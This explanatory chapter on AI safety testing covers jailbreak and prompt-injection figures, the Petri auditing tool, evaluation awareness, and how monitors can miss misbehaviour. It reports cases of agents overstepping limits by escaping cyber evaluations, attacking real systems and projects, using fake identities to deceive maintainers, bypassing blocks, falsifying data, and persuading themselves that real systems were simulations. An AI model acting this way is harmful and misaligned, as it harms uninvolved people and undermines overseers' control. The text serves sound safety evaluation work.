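Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent this skilled can do serious damage if it oversteps its instructions, so OpenAI tests what Astra does with tools as well as what it writes.

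### Multi-turn and agent tests in system cards

Most of these tests use the model without the released product's filters and monitors. The tests reveal weaknesses in the model itself, some of which attackers could not exploit in the product.

In the multi-turn jailbreak test, attackers adjust their strategy to Astra's replies. OpenAI did not use these attackers in training. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts, so allowing more attempts makes the test much harder. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 99% chance of resisting each one would pass about 90% of the time with 10 attempts and about 37% with 100. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure.

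OpenAI scores simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm by the percentage of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A conversation with one dangerous reply out of 20 would score 95%, although a person in distress might remember only that reply.

Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, which ran the agent competitions described earlier, tested it with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. Gray Swan estimated that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 0.21% failure rate in OpenAI's test, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3%, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist.

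According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 reached 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, and no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. The Gray Swan results for Opus 5 and Astra come from separate reports and may involve different attacks. If the browser scenarios are independent, the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 2.3%.

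Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, though its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in conversations about reducing harm. A new multi-turn test on election integrity produced fewer failures than before. Anthropic also tested direct misuse of coding and computer-use agents, and whether agents would run influence operations on their own. The prompt-injection tests it lists include adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses.

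OpenAI's tests of unrequested harm suggest a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| An error or warning blocks the agent's way | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
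| A second model forbids a command | Retrying or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| A very hard cyber exercise with a forbidden shortcut nearby | A substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

The rules on asking the user more than halved Sol's failures but barely changed Astra's. They lowered Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data-leak rate stayed at about 4.5%. Clearer instructions therefore seem unlikely to prevent most of Astra's remaining failures in these tasks.

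OpenAI built the warning and forbidden-command tests after Astra's training had finished, so they could not have been part of that training. The shortcut test followed an incident in July 2026, and OpenAI says it did not train the model on copies of the test. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the zero in the last row is some evidence that this training carried over. However, OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

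Public institutes can find faults that a test of the model alone would miss, including ones that arise only when parts of a product are combined. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US institute CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and found two flaws in the software around the model. CAISI's team first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, but combining them with a prompt injection produced an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using.

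### Petri

Building realistic environments by hand is slow, so Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which language models improvise them, in October 2025. A run has four steps:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, in what Petri calls a seed instruction.
2. An auditor model writes the target's system message, invents tools for it and starts the conversation.
3. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. It can also send further messages, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
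4. A judge model scores the finished transcript for misaligned behaviour and picks out the ones that researchers should read.

Anthropic designed the tool to replace the separate work of building environments, running models and reading every transcript. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent deletes irreplaceable files when a user asks for more disk space. The auditor could play the user and invent a folder listing that includes holiday photos. If the agent asked before deleting anything, the auditor could go back and make the user sound more hurried. Nobody would have to build a file system. But as with ToolEmu, there would be no real files to check afterward, so the judge has to work from the transcript.

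SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri found problems in all 14 models tested in its first trial, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, the problems included deception and whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. Because the auditor can go back and try again, the share of transcripts with problems is a poor measure of how often users would encounter them. The seed instructions also determine which problems the auditor looks for.

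Anthropic has used Petri when assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Other organisations can adapt it to their own scenarios, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra on difficult cyber exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Language models simulated all the tools, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It based the scenario on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects, tampering with software that other people would install.

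Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI gives a lower figure in its system card. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope. This figure may be lower because the scenario version or counting rules were different. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500 (0.4%). The change in instructions made a large difference, though the true rate after it could still be as high as 1.4%.

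Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. In some runs, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a sample of runs especially likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time, so the attacks did not happen simply because it overlooked them.

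AISI's result also reverses the ranking in OpenAI's shortcut test, where Sol attacked more than half the time and Astra never did. Astra may respect a boundary inside an exercise but misjudge one that involves the open internet. Greater skill could also explain part of AISI's result, because the 29.2% counts completed attacks and a weaker model may start an attack but fail to complete it. A developer who ran only one of the two tests would wrongly predict which model is safer in the other.

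### Tests that reached real systems

AISI could build this scenario because agents had already done something similar outside a simulation. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cyber evaluations, which used difficult problems from the academic benchmark ExploitGym.

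The evaluation's isolation had failed, and its agents were running without the safeguards on OpenAI's products. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that guardrails on US models also hindered the defenders, so Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight Chinese model.

OpenAI has since tightened isolation and begun monitoring all of Astra's agent work, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can alert people, who can then stop the run. OpenAI also paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements and said it would give outside testers recommended security controls.

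Anthropic's incidents happened during exercises it runs to measure a model's cyber skills before release. The agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, known as a flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January.

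| Model | Effect on real systems | How the model treated the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
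| An internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Attacked after it had been unable to abort the task |

The research model probably stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to deter and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

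Anthropic responded with stronger monitoring, more secure environments and requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added similar situations to its pre-release tests. Its earlier audits, which included Petri, had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Petri could probably have simulated such an exercise if someone had thought of it.

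AISI's own incident happened in July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' classifiers. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that they could not. The instructions did not explain how agents could use the internet.

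AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

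The counts imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A single unusual run could therefore have raised the count in later runs, which an ordinary confidence interval would not reflect.

Faulty instructions also contributed, because in some runs the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do in other runs, where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is adding detailed network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It will also require testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default.

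Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was one of two outside testers to disclose such cases on the same day in August. Help Net Security's list of incidents during testing also includes a case in which an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

### Realism against isolation

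AISI had good reason to allow internet access, because an agent that cannot download a tool may fail at a task that a real attacker would complete, leading the tester to underestimate the danger. Access also revealed how an agent treats strangers when its task is hard, which AISI was not trying to measure. AISI could not have observed this as directly in a sealed network, where the agent would encounter no strangers.

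Some of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer who had to deal with the fake identities. The harm also grows with the model's skill, and a badly isolated test looks safe when the agent is too weak to break into anything. AISI says that it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved.

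Simulated tools avoid this problem, but the results depend on how convincing the simulation is. Testers can also put real software inside a closed environment. AISI used a closed environment in a later test, Zero Energy, which simulated a company network with no planted weakness and no internet connection. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

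Even that test had a configuration error. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The error made the exercise easier but put no outsider at risk, because the internet was off. The test also left out some of what makes a real attack difficult. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

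Isolating an agent therefore limits what testers can learn about its conduct more than what they can learn about its skill. Testers can recover some of the lost information by rebuilding real incidents as simulations, as both AISI and Anthropic have done. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testers can use these reconstructions to check whether a known failure has become rarer, but not to discover failures that have not happened yet.

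### Evaluation awareness

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in that reconstruction only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is if the model treats the test as a game in which no one is harmed, or better if it behaves well because it expects to be graded.

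Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, and let $m_a$ and $m_u$ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not. The test measures

$$m = a\,m_a + (1-a)\,m_u.$$

The rate in ordinary use is closer to $m_u$. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then $m_a = 0$ and $m_u = m/(1-a)$. A measured rate of 1% would then correspond to 2% in real use if the model recognised half the tests, and to 10% if it recognised nine in ten. If it recognised every test, the result could not be used to estimate $m_u$.

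Testers usually estimate $a$ from the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and found that it stated awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Doubling Astra's rate to allow for awareness would still leave it around 0.3%. But Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence, because the model often showed awareness and the testing period was short.

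OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending while a language model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A judge comparing Astra's simulated endings with the originals mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

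Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement.

OpenAI's monitor may also have failed to recognise some misbehaviour, which could explain some of the missing flags. It judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. Checking a sample of the actions by hand, without the reasoning, would help to show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

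A model's statements about its environment can also be wrong. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have raised no alarm, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

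This affects how to interpret AISI's results for Astra. The model often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified the flaws that revealed the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% overstates the danger to real projects. But a model that can wrongly convince itself it is in a simulation might attack a real project for the same stated reason. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

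Isolating an agent does not necessarily hide the tester's identity either. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and some of its recent research activities.

### What developers choose to test and publish

A developer decides which tests to run, when to retire them and how prominently to report the results. OpenAI dropped two older sets of prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Dropping them is reasonable for measuring progress, but it removes a check on whether an old weakness has returned. Many of the remaining tests use cases that earlier models handled badly, so they favour newer models in comparisons and do not represent ordinary use.

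Some omissions in developers' reports become visible only when outsiders run their own tests. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, reported that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figures. As with Cisco's study, part of the gap could come from extra attempts. A published test that allowed the same number of attempts in both settings would have shown how much.

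Even a full system card may have fewer readers than the announcement published with it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out AISI's findings, which were in the system card. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in publicizing the findings, but readers can easily compare the two documents.

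Incident reports depend on what a developer looks for in its own records. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which the company found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had said it was in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
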